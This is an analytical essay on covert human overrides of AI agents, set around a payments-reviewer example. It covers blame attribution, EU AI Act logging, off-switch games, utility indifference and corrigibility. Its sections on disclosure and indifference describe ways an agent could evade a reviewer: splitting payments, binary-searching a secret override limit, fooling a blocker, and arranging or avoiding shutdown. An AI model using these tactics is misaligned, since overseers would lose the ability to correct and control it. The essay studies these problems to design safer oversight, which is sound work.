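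If people judged software the same way, the payments agent whose "pay" became "hold" would resemble the unwilling Bill under the drug, because someone else produced an action it had not chosen. People who knew about the reviewer would hold the agent responsible for very little of what happened. People who didn't know about her would be like readers whose copy of the story left out the hijackers, and they would rate the agent's responsibility near the top of the scale, like that of the Bill who acted under no pressure.

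### How much the action mattered

A mathematical model of such judgements helps to show where outsiders go wrong. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, propose that people assign credit and blame by adding two things together:

responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected performance) + w₂ × (pivotality)

The first term in brackets is how much an action changes our view of how well the person will do in future. The second, pivotality, is how close the action came to deciding the outcome. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts, and α adjusts the result to the rating scale. Pivotality is 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on the action. If a candidate wins by four votes to three, each supporter has a pivotality of 1. If she wins by five to two, one other supporter would have to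 switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each has a pivotality of 1/2.

To test the second part, the researchers told 41 people about gardeners who chose between two fertilisers, one with a 70% chance of making a flower grow and the other with a 30% chance. Participants also learned what would have happened with the other fertiliser. They gave more credit and blame when the choice made a difference. They blamed a gardener more for picking the weaker fertiliser, especially if the stronger one would have worked. Across this experiment and an earlier one, the full model fitted people's ratings better than either part alone.

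Under the model, the payments agent has a pivotality of 1/2 when it proposes "hold" while the reviewer stands by, because the outcome would depend on its choice only if she were absent. An outsider who doesn't know about her assumes a pivotality of 1 and gives the agent too much credit.

An actual override leads to a worse mistake, because the outsider learns from an action the agent did not choose. Suppose she starts, as before, by thinking the agent is equally likely to be careful, and hold 90% of suspicious invoices, or careless, and hold 20%. After seeing a hold that she takes for the agent's own, she raises her forecast of another hold from 55% to 77%. Seeing the agent's original "pay" would have lowered her forecast to 28%, so the agent gains credit when its proposal should have counted against it.

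Telling her about the reviewer might not fully correct this. When a flower would have grown with either fertiliser, its growth was no evidence of skill under the model, but participants still tended to think the gardener was skilled rather than bad.

### When the human and the machine both fail

In the example, the reviewer misses five bad payments, and someone will want to know who is to blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied the same kind of joint failure in cars in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. A primary driver drives, and a secondary driver watches and can override. Either driver can be a human or a machine. A human driver with a machine backup resembles Toyota's "Guardian Angel" system, and a machine driver with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot. For comparison, the researchers included cars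 with two humans, two machines or a single driver.

The researchers described two kinds of accident. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is safely on course and the secondary driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The machine's score also combined ratings of the car and of the company that made it.

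After a bad intervention, people blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no significant difference between humans and machines. After a missed intervention, when both had failed, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. A machine that drove alone received an average blame rating of 75.6, but one that made the same mistake with a human as backup received 59.5. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence did not explain the gap between human and machine. That gap disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

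These participants knew who had done what. If the reviewer were hidden, the public would see a missed fraud as the failure of a machine working alone. If her role later came out, and people judged payments as they judge cars, they would blame the agent and its maker less and assign her a large share of the blame. Secrecy also shields her from blame for bad interventions. People readily blame a human who wrongly overrides a machine, but they can't do so if they think the machine made the decision.

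In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. When both the human and the machine fail, the operator takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled, which protects the technology and its makers as a crumple zone protects a driver. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. Awad and colleagues describe a similar reaction to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, although investigators found no evidence for it.

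A hidden reviewer can't serve as a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the agent's failures, while nobody knows she exists. But if an investigation into the five frauds she missed finds her, secrecy makes her position worse, because the agent has already been credited with the 95 she stopped. Unless the company recorded her overrides, she can't show that she caught 95% of the frauds.

### Whether anyone is responsible

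Elish is concerned with humans who get too much blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do, even when they cause serious harm. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control what it does, but Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict or control machines that learn as they work.

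Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, he argued, the programmer may not have been able to foresee it, the commander did not choose it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

A covert override closes the responsibility gap for the action the human changed. The payments reviewer knew what she was doing when she chose "hold", and she had full control over that action. But outsiders who see an unexplained action by a learning machine may think they have found a responsibility gap, and the company can easily excuse itself by saying the AI behaved unpredictably. A secret human would not fully meet Sparrow's demand, because someone would be responsible for the attack but the victims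 and the courts would not know whom to hold to account.

Ordinary people may respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the AI. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the US, Japan and Germany, found them rather willing to hold AI systems morally responsible, even though the researchers had tried to separate moral responsibility from merely causing something. If a human secretly chose the action, people who blame the AI are blaming the wrong party, whether or not an AI can deserve blame.

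Other philosophers deny that there is a gap in culpability. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that some harms are nobody's fault, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on the people who designed, built or regulated the machine. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable.

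This view seems right about many ordinary failures, but it depends on people knowing how risky the machine is. Suppose a developer learns that its agent makes risky proposals on 10% of invoices and sells it unchanged. If someone then removes the reviewer and losses follow, the developer is plainly at fault. But if the company using the agent hides the overrides from the developer too, the developer sees an error rate of 0.5% and has a reasonable excuse, and much of the blame moves to whoever hid them. Someone can therefore be at fault for hiding overrides, whether or not the overrides themselves were wise.

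### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for avoiding such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to the whole system of people and machines. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

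Neither condition requires a human to approve every action, so an engineer who never touches the finished machine may have some meaningful control. Someone who presses a button may not have meaningful control if they don't understand what will follow.

A covert override can improve tracking. The company doesn't want to pay fraudsters, and the agent responds to that reason more reliably with a reviewer than alone. The reviewer may also satisfy the tracing condition herself, if she has the time and information to judge each invoice and knows she may have to answer for her decisions. A remote worker who looks after many robotaxis at once may not have enough time or information.

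Other people misunderstand what the agent can do, including a manager who expands its duties because of the 0.5% figure and customers who rely on the agent. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so the system might still pass even if the people making the most important decisions about it are misinformed. A stricter test would require the people who decide where to use the system to know how it performs without the reviewer.

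### Override and logging in EU law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act limits who may hold the override power in Article 14. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 12 of the Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their makers and users can identify risks and monitor how they work. Articles 19 and 26 require makers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. The Act does not expressly require logs to show the proposed action beside the executed one, but a log without the overrides would be poor at identifying risks, since it would omit 95 of the payments agent's 100 risky proposals. The Act comes closest to requiring logs to name the human in its rules on remote biometric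 identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must identify the people who checked the results.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. A figure that included a hidden reviewer's corrections would mislead any buyer who planned to use the system without that reviewer. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but it does not generally require them to say that a human may be changing what the AI does.

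The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Robotaxis fall mainly under separate rules for approving vehicles. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so these rules would let the company leave its reviewer out of the logs. Accounting, contract or securities law might still require it to keep a true record.

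## Whether disclosing overrides makes oversight safer

A company that keeps an accurate record for its auditors still has to decide what to tell the agent. It can say nothing, give general notice that a reviewer may replace the agent's actions, or give case notice that a reviewer has replaced a particular action. The choice affects what the agent learns about the company's wishes and whether it has any reason to evade the reviewer.

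### The case for secrecy

An agent can't plan around a reviewer it doesn't know about. Suppose a payment is worth 1 to the payments agent if it goes through and nothing if the reviewer stops it, and she stops half of them. If the agent knows this, it values sending a payment through the usual queue at 0.5. It values splitting the payment into small sums she won't notice at 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the extra work. An agent that expects every payment to go through values the usual queue at 1, so it has no reason to split anything.

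Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can get round overrides. It can steer towards situations where overrides restrict it less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also adapt its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by making its inner workings look falsely reassuring to an overseer. Learning algorithms that ignore overrides have no incentive to do either.

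Case notices can also reveal the override rule. Suppose the reviewer stops every payment above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $100,000. An agent that hears about each override can try $50,000, then $25,000 if that payment was stopped or $75,000 if it went through, and keep halving the range. After ten payments, it has narrowed the limit to a range of about $98.

Secrecy also gives the company better evidence of how the agent would behave without a reviewer, because the agent can't be behaving well to satisfy a reviewer it doesn't know about.

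These arguments are strong, but the incentive argument depends on what the agent learns as well as what the company tells it. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent in the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues learned to produce adversarial examples that fooled the program trained to block its catastrophic actions. An agent can learn from rewards alone that some attempts get through. It can therefore adapt to a reviewer the company has hidden from it, or have a learning algorithm that ignores a reviewer it has been told about.

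Overrides are also hard to keep secret. Failed payments leave traces, and a later model may encounter text about the practice published by the company or its former employees. The company then has an agent with evidence that the reviewer exists and that the company hid her.

### An override as evidence of what the overseer wants

The main cost of secrecy is that it withholds a correction. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the company doesn't want a certain kind of payment. The reviewer overrides 90% of unwanted actions and, by mistake, 5% of wanted ones. If the agent learns that she has overridden this payment, Bayes' rule gives

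P(unwanted | override) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.475, or about 94.7%

One disclosed override nearly settles the question. Now suppose that she overrides the payment secretly, and the agent wrongly believes that it would see any override. It sees none and takes her silence for approval:

P(unwanted | no override) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.525, or about 9.5%

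The reviewer overrode the payment because she judged it wrong, yet the agent is now more confident that the payment was right. If she silently overrides a second payment of this kind, and the agent treats the two silences as independent evidence, the probability it assigns to being wrong drops to 1.1%.

The agent makes this mistake because it falsely believes that overrides are visible. An agent that has never heard of overrides draws no conclusion from silence, and neither does one that knows they may be secret. Both stay at 50% unless they learn something from the results of the payment. The worst case is a company that tells its agent "a reviewer will reject anything improper" and then secretly overrides it.

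The probability that an overridden action was unwanted depends on how often the agent goes wrong. If only one action in ten is unwanted, a disclosed override raises that probability to 67%, so a third of the overseer's overrides are mistakes. The agent may know something about these cases that the overseer doesn't, such as that a supplier confirmed a new account in an earlier message, but it can point this out only if it learns of the override.

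### Deferring because the human may know better

If disclosure gives an agent a motive to evade the reviewer, one remedy is to design the agent so that it benefits from her decisions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
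- It can propose the action and wait, and she either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

In the earlier example, a suspicious payment has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of costing 100, so paying at once is worth −4.05 on average. If a held payment counts as 0, waiting for a reviewer who always decides correctly is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which makes waiting the best option.

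The argument also works for a confident agent. If only one payment in a thousand is unwanted, paying at once is worth 0.899 and waiting is worth 0.999. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

U is the action's value to the human, and E denotes expected value. The first term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once. In the two examples, Δ is 0.95 and 0.1. Δ is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

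Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The comparison holds only if the human's choice depends on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

The game assumes something like general notice, because the robot has to know that the human can stop it. It doesn't require case notice, since the benefit of waiting comes from the human's decision taking effect, whether or not the robot learns of it. A perfect covert reviewer would produce the same outcomes, but the robot would not have chosen to defer to her, and nothing in its reasoning would count against bypassing her if it later found a way.

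### Where deference breaks down

Real reviewers make mistakes, so suppose the reviewer decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the payment is wanted. In the example where one payment in a thousand is unwanted, waiting is worth 0.999 − 1.099*e*. This falls below 0.899 once *e* exceeds about 9%, and the agent then does better by making the payment without review. When one payment in twenty is unwanted, waiting is worth 0.95 − 5.95*e*, and the agent does better by holding the payment itself once *e* exceeds about 16%. An unreliable reviewer is therefore more dangerous with a confident agent, because that agent's alternative to waiting is to make the payment.

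Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

The term π′ measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she doesn't overrule it at random, and the second is what it would lose if she did. The paper's example of a robot that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child a large off switch.

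*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. If the human is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

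*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines the same trade-off from the robot's side. When the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that estimates her preferences can do better than one that always obeys. But if its model of her preferences omits something she cares about, it obeys less than it should. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, so a model that is too complex is safer than one that is too simple.

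Errors in the robot's own values are more serious. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so it values the bad version of the risky option at 54. In half of those cases the risky option is bad, and the robot takes it whatever the human advises. This contributes −2.5 to the expected result, a loss larger than anything the human can gain when the robot works properly. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

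Carey then makes the robot shut down automatically on command. The human can now get an expected value of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where she can give the command. The faulty robot knows about the mechanism, so it takes another route if there is one. This supports secrecy, since a robot that didn't know about the mechanism would have no reason to look for another route. It also shows that uncertainty about preferences can't replace an override that works when the robot's values are wrong.

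Private information causes problems even when the robot's values are right and the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with.

| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
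|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She can then infer something about the code from the assistant's decision to ask.

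Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the assistant less information or the human more can make the assistant defer less. A company therefore can't assume that withholding information from an agent makes it more deferential. However, their result concerns information about the situation. Both players know the rules of the game, including that the human can intervene, whereas covert overrides hide one of those rules.

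*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the further assumptions that an AI values learning and that it is certain to learn what people actually prefer. If either is false, the AI has less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her preferences elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

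### Making the agent indifferent

Utility indifference aims to let an agent know about an override without giving it any reason to resist. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An ordinary AI would try to get control of the detonator first. Armstrong changes its utility function, the numbers that rank outcomes for it, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the explosives go off. For outcomes in which they do, the new utility is

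new utility = old utility − average utility if they go off + average utility if they don't

The averages cover possible worlds with the same history up to that moment. The AI still knows the detonator exists but gains nothing by disabling it.

The same change works in the payments example. The company compensates the agent for each override, so a stopped payment is worth 1 to the agent, the same as one that goes through. Using the normal queue is now worth 1 and evading the reviewer is still worth 0.9, so the agent uses the queue even though it knows the reviewer will stop half its payments.

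Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call a closely related result "effective disbelief". If an agent gets a fixed reward whenever a certain event happens, and can't affect the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible. For example, if a gambler will receive the same sum on heads no matter how they bet, they can ignore heads and bet everything on tails.

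Indifference therefore offers much of what makes secrecy attractive, without requiring the AI to believe anything false. An online discussion of Armstrong's idea, *ai indifference through utility manipulation*, considers making the AI certain that the explosion won't happen instead. One participant answers that this would have the same effect but require a false belief. The AI might work out that humans had altered its beliefs, and why, and then change them back. It could also later discover that an "impossible" event had happened. An agent that discovers a covert override is in much the same position.

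However, indifference has its own serious flaws. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent with a shutdown button that receives similar compensation, and find that it will not make even a small effort to keep the button effective. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it has no reason to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation cancels any loss from ignoring the command.

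The compensation can also reward the agent for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for a shutdown then rises to 10, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". A payments agent with the same flaw might make its least successful payments look suspicious so that the reviewer stops them.

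An indifferent agent can also evade the reviewer as a side effect of pursuing something else. If splitting payments saved 0.01 instead of costing 0.1, it would be worth 1.01, and the agent would split them. Carey makes the same objection to a simple version of indifference, under which a robot would avoid its off switch for a trivial benefit.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, discuss an improved method, causal indifference. Under this method, the agent is evaluated on how well it would do if someone set the instruction from outside, so it has a reason to prepare for every instruction it might receive. This deals with the building-site problem but gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt therefore require that the agent obey a shutdown command, ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, and behave so that shutting it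 down does no harm. They report that no algorithm had yet given a system an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

Indifference may also not last. Armstrong warns that an AI that redesigns itself might undermine its indifference, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete its compensation for a change of goals without expecting to lose anything. A participant in the online discussion objects that an AI's utility calculation may be spread through its whole system instead of sitting in one piece of code. This is a fair description of current language models, whose developers can train them to accept overrides but have no utility function to edit.

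### How much notice to give

Neither design determines how much an agent should know. The table uses the earlier example of the agent that starts at 50% and whose unwanted payment the reviewer overrode.

| Notice | Probability the agent gives to "unwanted" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the agent expects to see any override | 9.5% | It takes a correction for approval |
| General notice that overrides may be secret | 50% | It may rely on the reviewer or look for gaps |
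| General notice, then case notice after the task | 50% during the task, 94.7% afterwards | It may repeat the mistake in the meantime |
| Immediate case notice | 94.7% | It can work out the override rule |

General notice takes little effort and prevents the worst error, but it doesn't teach the agent which actions were wrong. It also weakens the company's evidence about how the agent behaves alone. The company can recover some of that evidence by not saying which actions the reviewer checks, because a careful proposal then shows at least that the agent is careful when it can't tell whether anyone is looking.

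Telling the agent about a specific override immediately is useful when the agent is likely to repeat the mistake within the same task. It also lets the agent adjust its later steps. For example, an agent that doesn't know a reviewer stopped its payment may tell the supplier, in good faith, that the money is on its way.

If the company tells the agent about an override afterward, it can observe the agent for a while before correcting it. Psychologists do something similar when an experiment involves deception, which they explain to participants at the end. The comparison is weaker for a language model because the session in which it made the mistake may be over. A model that starts its next task with an empty transcript won't know about the notice unless the company adds it to the model's instructions or uses it in training. A notice used only in training may improve the next model but doesn't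 help the current one.

A company could combine these options by explaining its general practice from the start, announcing overrides at once when later steps depend on them, and disclosing the rest at the end of a test. It would have to keep to this policy, because an agent that expects prompt notice will again read silence as approval.

### Deliberating about a choice that can't take effect

Disclosure raises the question of whether the payments agent can still deliberate about paying a suspicious invoice if it knows that a perfect reviewer will hold every one.

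Peter van Inwagen argues in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that deliberating between two actions requires believing that both are possible. In his example, someone in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other locked, but has no idea which. This person can wonder which door will open and decide which handle to try, but can't deliberate about which door to leave by.

Dana Nelkin, in *Deliberative Alternatives* (2004), rejects this requirement. She argues that people who deliberate rationally must believe their deliberation will explain what they do. They can believe this even if they think earlier causes have settled the outcome. Derk Pereboom defends two related conditions in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). Someone deliberating must not already be certain which action they will take, and must believe that if they judged one of the actions best, they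 would normally take it for that reason.

On all three accounts, the payments agent can deliberate about whether to propose "pay" or "hold", since it believes it can propose either, and its reasoning will determine which. But it can't deliberate about whether to get the invoice paid, because it knows its judgement will make no difference to that.

A disclosed device like Black's would be different, because an agent that knew the device would stop it from choosing "pay" would be certain of its choice in advance. On van Inwagen's and Pereboom's views, it could no longer deliberate between "pay" and "hold". It could still ask whether holding the invoice was right, but only as a question about the invoice, not about what to do. How Nelkin's condition applies is less clear, because the agent's own reasoning might still lead it to "hold" and explain that choice.

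Overseers who disclose their practice therefore have a reason to leave the agent's choice alone and replace only the executed action. They also have to give the agent a reason to choose well. If both proposals lead to a hold, an agent that cares only about the payment has no reason to check the invoice. The company can change this by scoring the proposals themselves, or by having the reviewer read the agent's reasons before she decides, so that the proposal matters as advice even when it isn't carried out.

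### Pilots who did not know about MCAS

In the best-documented case of harm from an undisclosed override, a machine overrode people. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The original version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

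On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In their final report (October 2019), Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor, because this made it harder for the crew to respond properly. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used.

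In its September 2020 report, a US House of Representatives committee was harsher, accusing Boeing of a "culture of concealment". The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed that airline pilots would quickly recognise the problem as a familiar type of fault.

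The pilots were like an agent that sees the results of overrides without knowing that overrides exist. They could tell that something kept pushing the nose down, but they had to find the cause while alarms sounded and the aircraft descended. A payments agent that blamed the bank for its failed transfers might try another route and unintentionally work against the reviewer.

The second crash shows that disclosure is not enough when a crew has no workable way to correct the system. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air accident, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had some notice of it. They switched off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing's instructions required, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

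The comparison with AI oversight is imperfect because MCAS overrode pilots who were meant to have the final say, whereas the payments reviewer is meant to have the final say over the agent she overrides. MCAS still shows that an override can be wrong, and that whoever is working with the affected system can report the error only if they know what happened. It doesn't show that the agent should be able to defeat the reviewer's overrides. In the example where a third of those overrides are mistakes, the agent needs a way to object even if the reviewer keeps the power to decide.

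### What information does to language models

The evidence on how disclosure affects AI models is indirect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a method similar to the one Lindsey had used on Claude. The researchers injected concepts such as love and death while the model processed an opening exchange, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With no background information, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible and explaining how earlier internal states can reach later ones, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

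The other conditions make it less clear that accurate information helps a model notice interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also told the model, falsely, that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. With the same document, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when they described the intervention correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they asked only a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, the model's accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document on introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

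Context clearly affects what these models report, but its accuracy was not the most important factor. The Qwen model's layers also contained information that was missing from its answers. After an injection, the signal for "yes" was often strong in the middle and later layers but weakened just before the output. If a model answers "no" when an overseer asks whether anyone has interfered with it, the overseer can't conclude that the interference left no trace.

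Secrecy may also be getting harder. Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025) that language models can often tell when someone is testing them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that this increasingly complicates assessments of the most advanced models. Secrecy is valuable because it lets reviewers see how a model behaves when it thinks no one is watching. If models more often suspect that someone is watching, hiding the reviewer no longer guarantees this. A model could behave well because it wrongly suspects a test, or badly because it wrongly thinks its actions have no real effects.

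None of these studies directly compares disclosed with covert overrides. A suitable trial would give copies of one agent the same invoices under three reviewers, one who keeps her overrides secret, one who gives general notice that she overrides some actions, and one who reports each override. It would compare the copies' proposals and any attempts to get around their reviewer, both while the reviewer is there and after she leaves. Until someone runs such a trial, claims that disclosure or secrecy makes oversight safer rest on models of incentives and on analogies.

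### Honesty towards AI

One argument for disclosure is that it could help a model trust its developer. In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with the model but has to weigh this against other needs, such as testing it in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to run for real. It hopes at least to find ways to "help Claude trust us when it counts". It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Telling a model that its actions may sometimes be overridden fits this position well, since a company can be open about the practice without announcing every test.

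Lukas Finnveden gives a strategic reason for honesty in *Being honest with AIs* (2025). People may one day want to make agreements with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, for instance by offering them something in return for admitting to those goals. An AI with good reason to think its developers lie will not believe the offer. Finnveden would still allow some deceptive tests, but he suggests that developers reserve a phrase for statements they guarantee to be true.

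The proposal would let a company keep some overrides secret and still have a way to tell the agent the truth. It depends on the company never attaching the phrase to a false statement, because doing so once could undermine every other statement that carries it. The agent also needs some way to know about the policy, and a company that controls everything the agent reads can't easily prove that it has followed the policy.

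In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that developers constrain, deceive and watch AI systems in ways that would raise ethical questions if done to humans. They conclude that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension, and call for research that serves both. On this view, a covert override might wrong the agent even if it protects the supplier's money, provided that the agent can be wronged.

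It is uncertain whether an AI agent has interests, and the answer affects the override and its concealment differently. Stopping a payment to a fraudster is easy to justify even if the agent has interests, because people routinely stop each other's mistakes. Hiding the intervention needs a separate justification, such as a test that would not work if the agent knew about it. That justification lapses when the test ends, and the company can then tell the agent or its successor what the reviewer changed.
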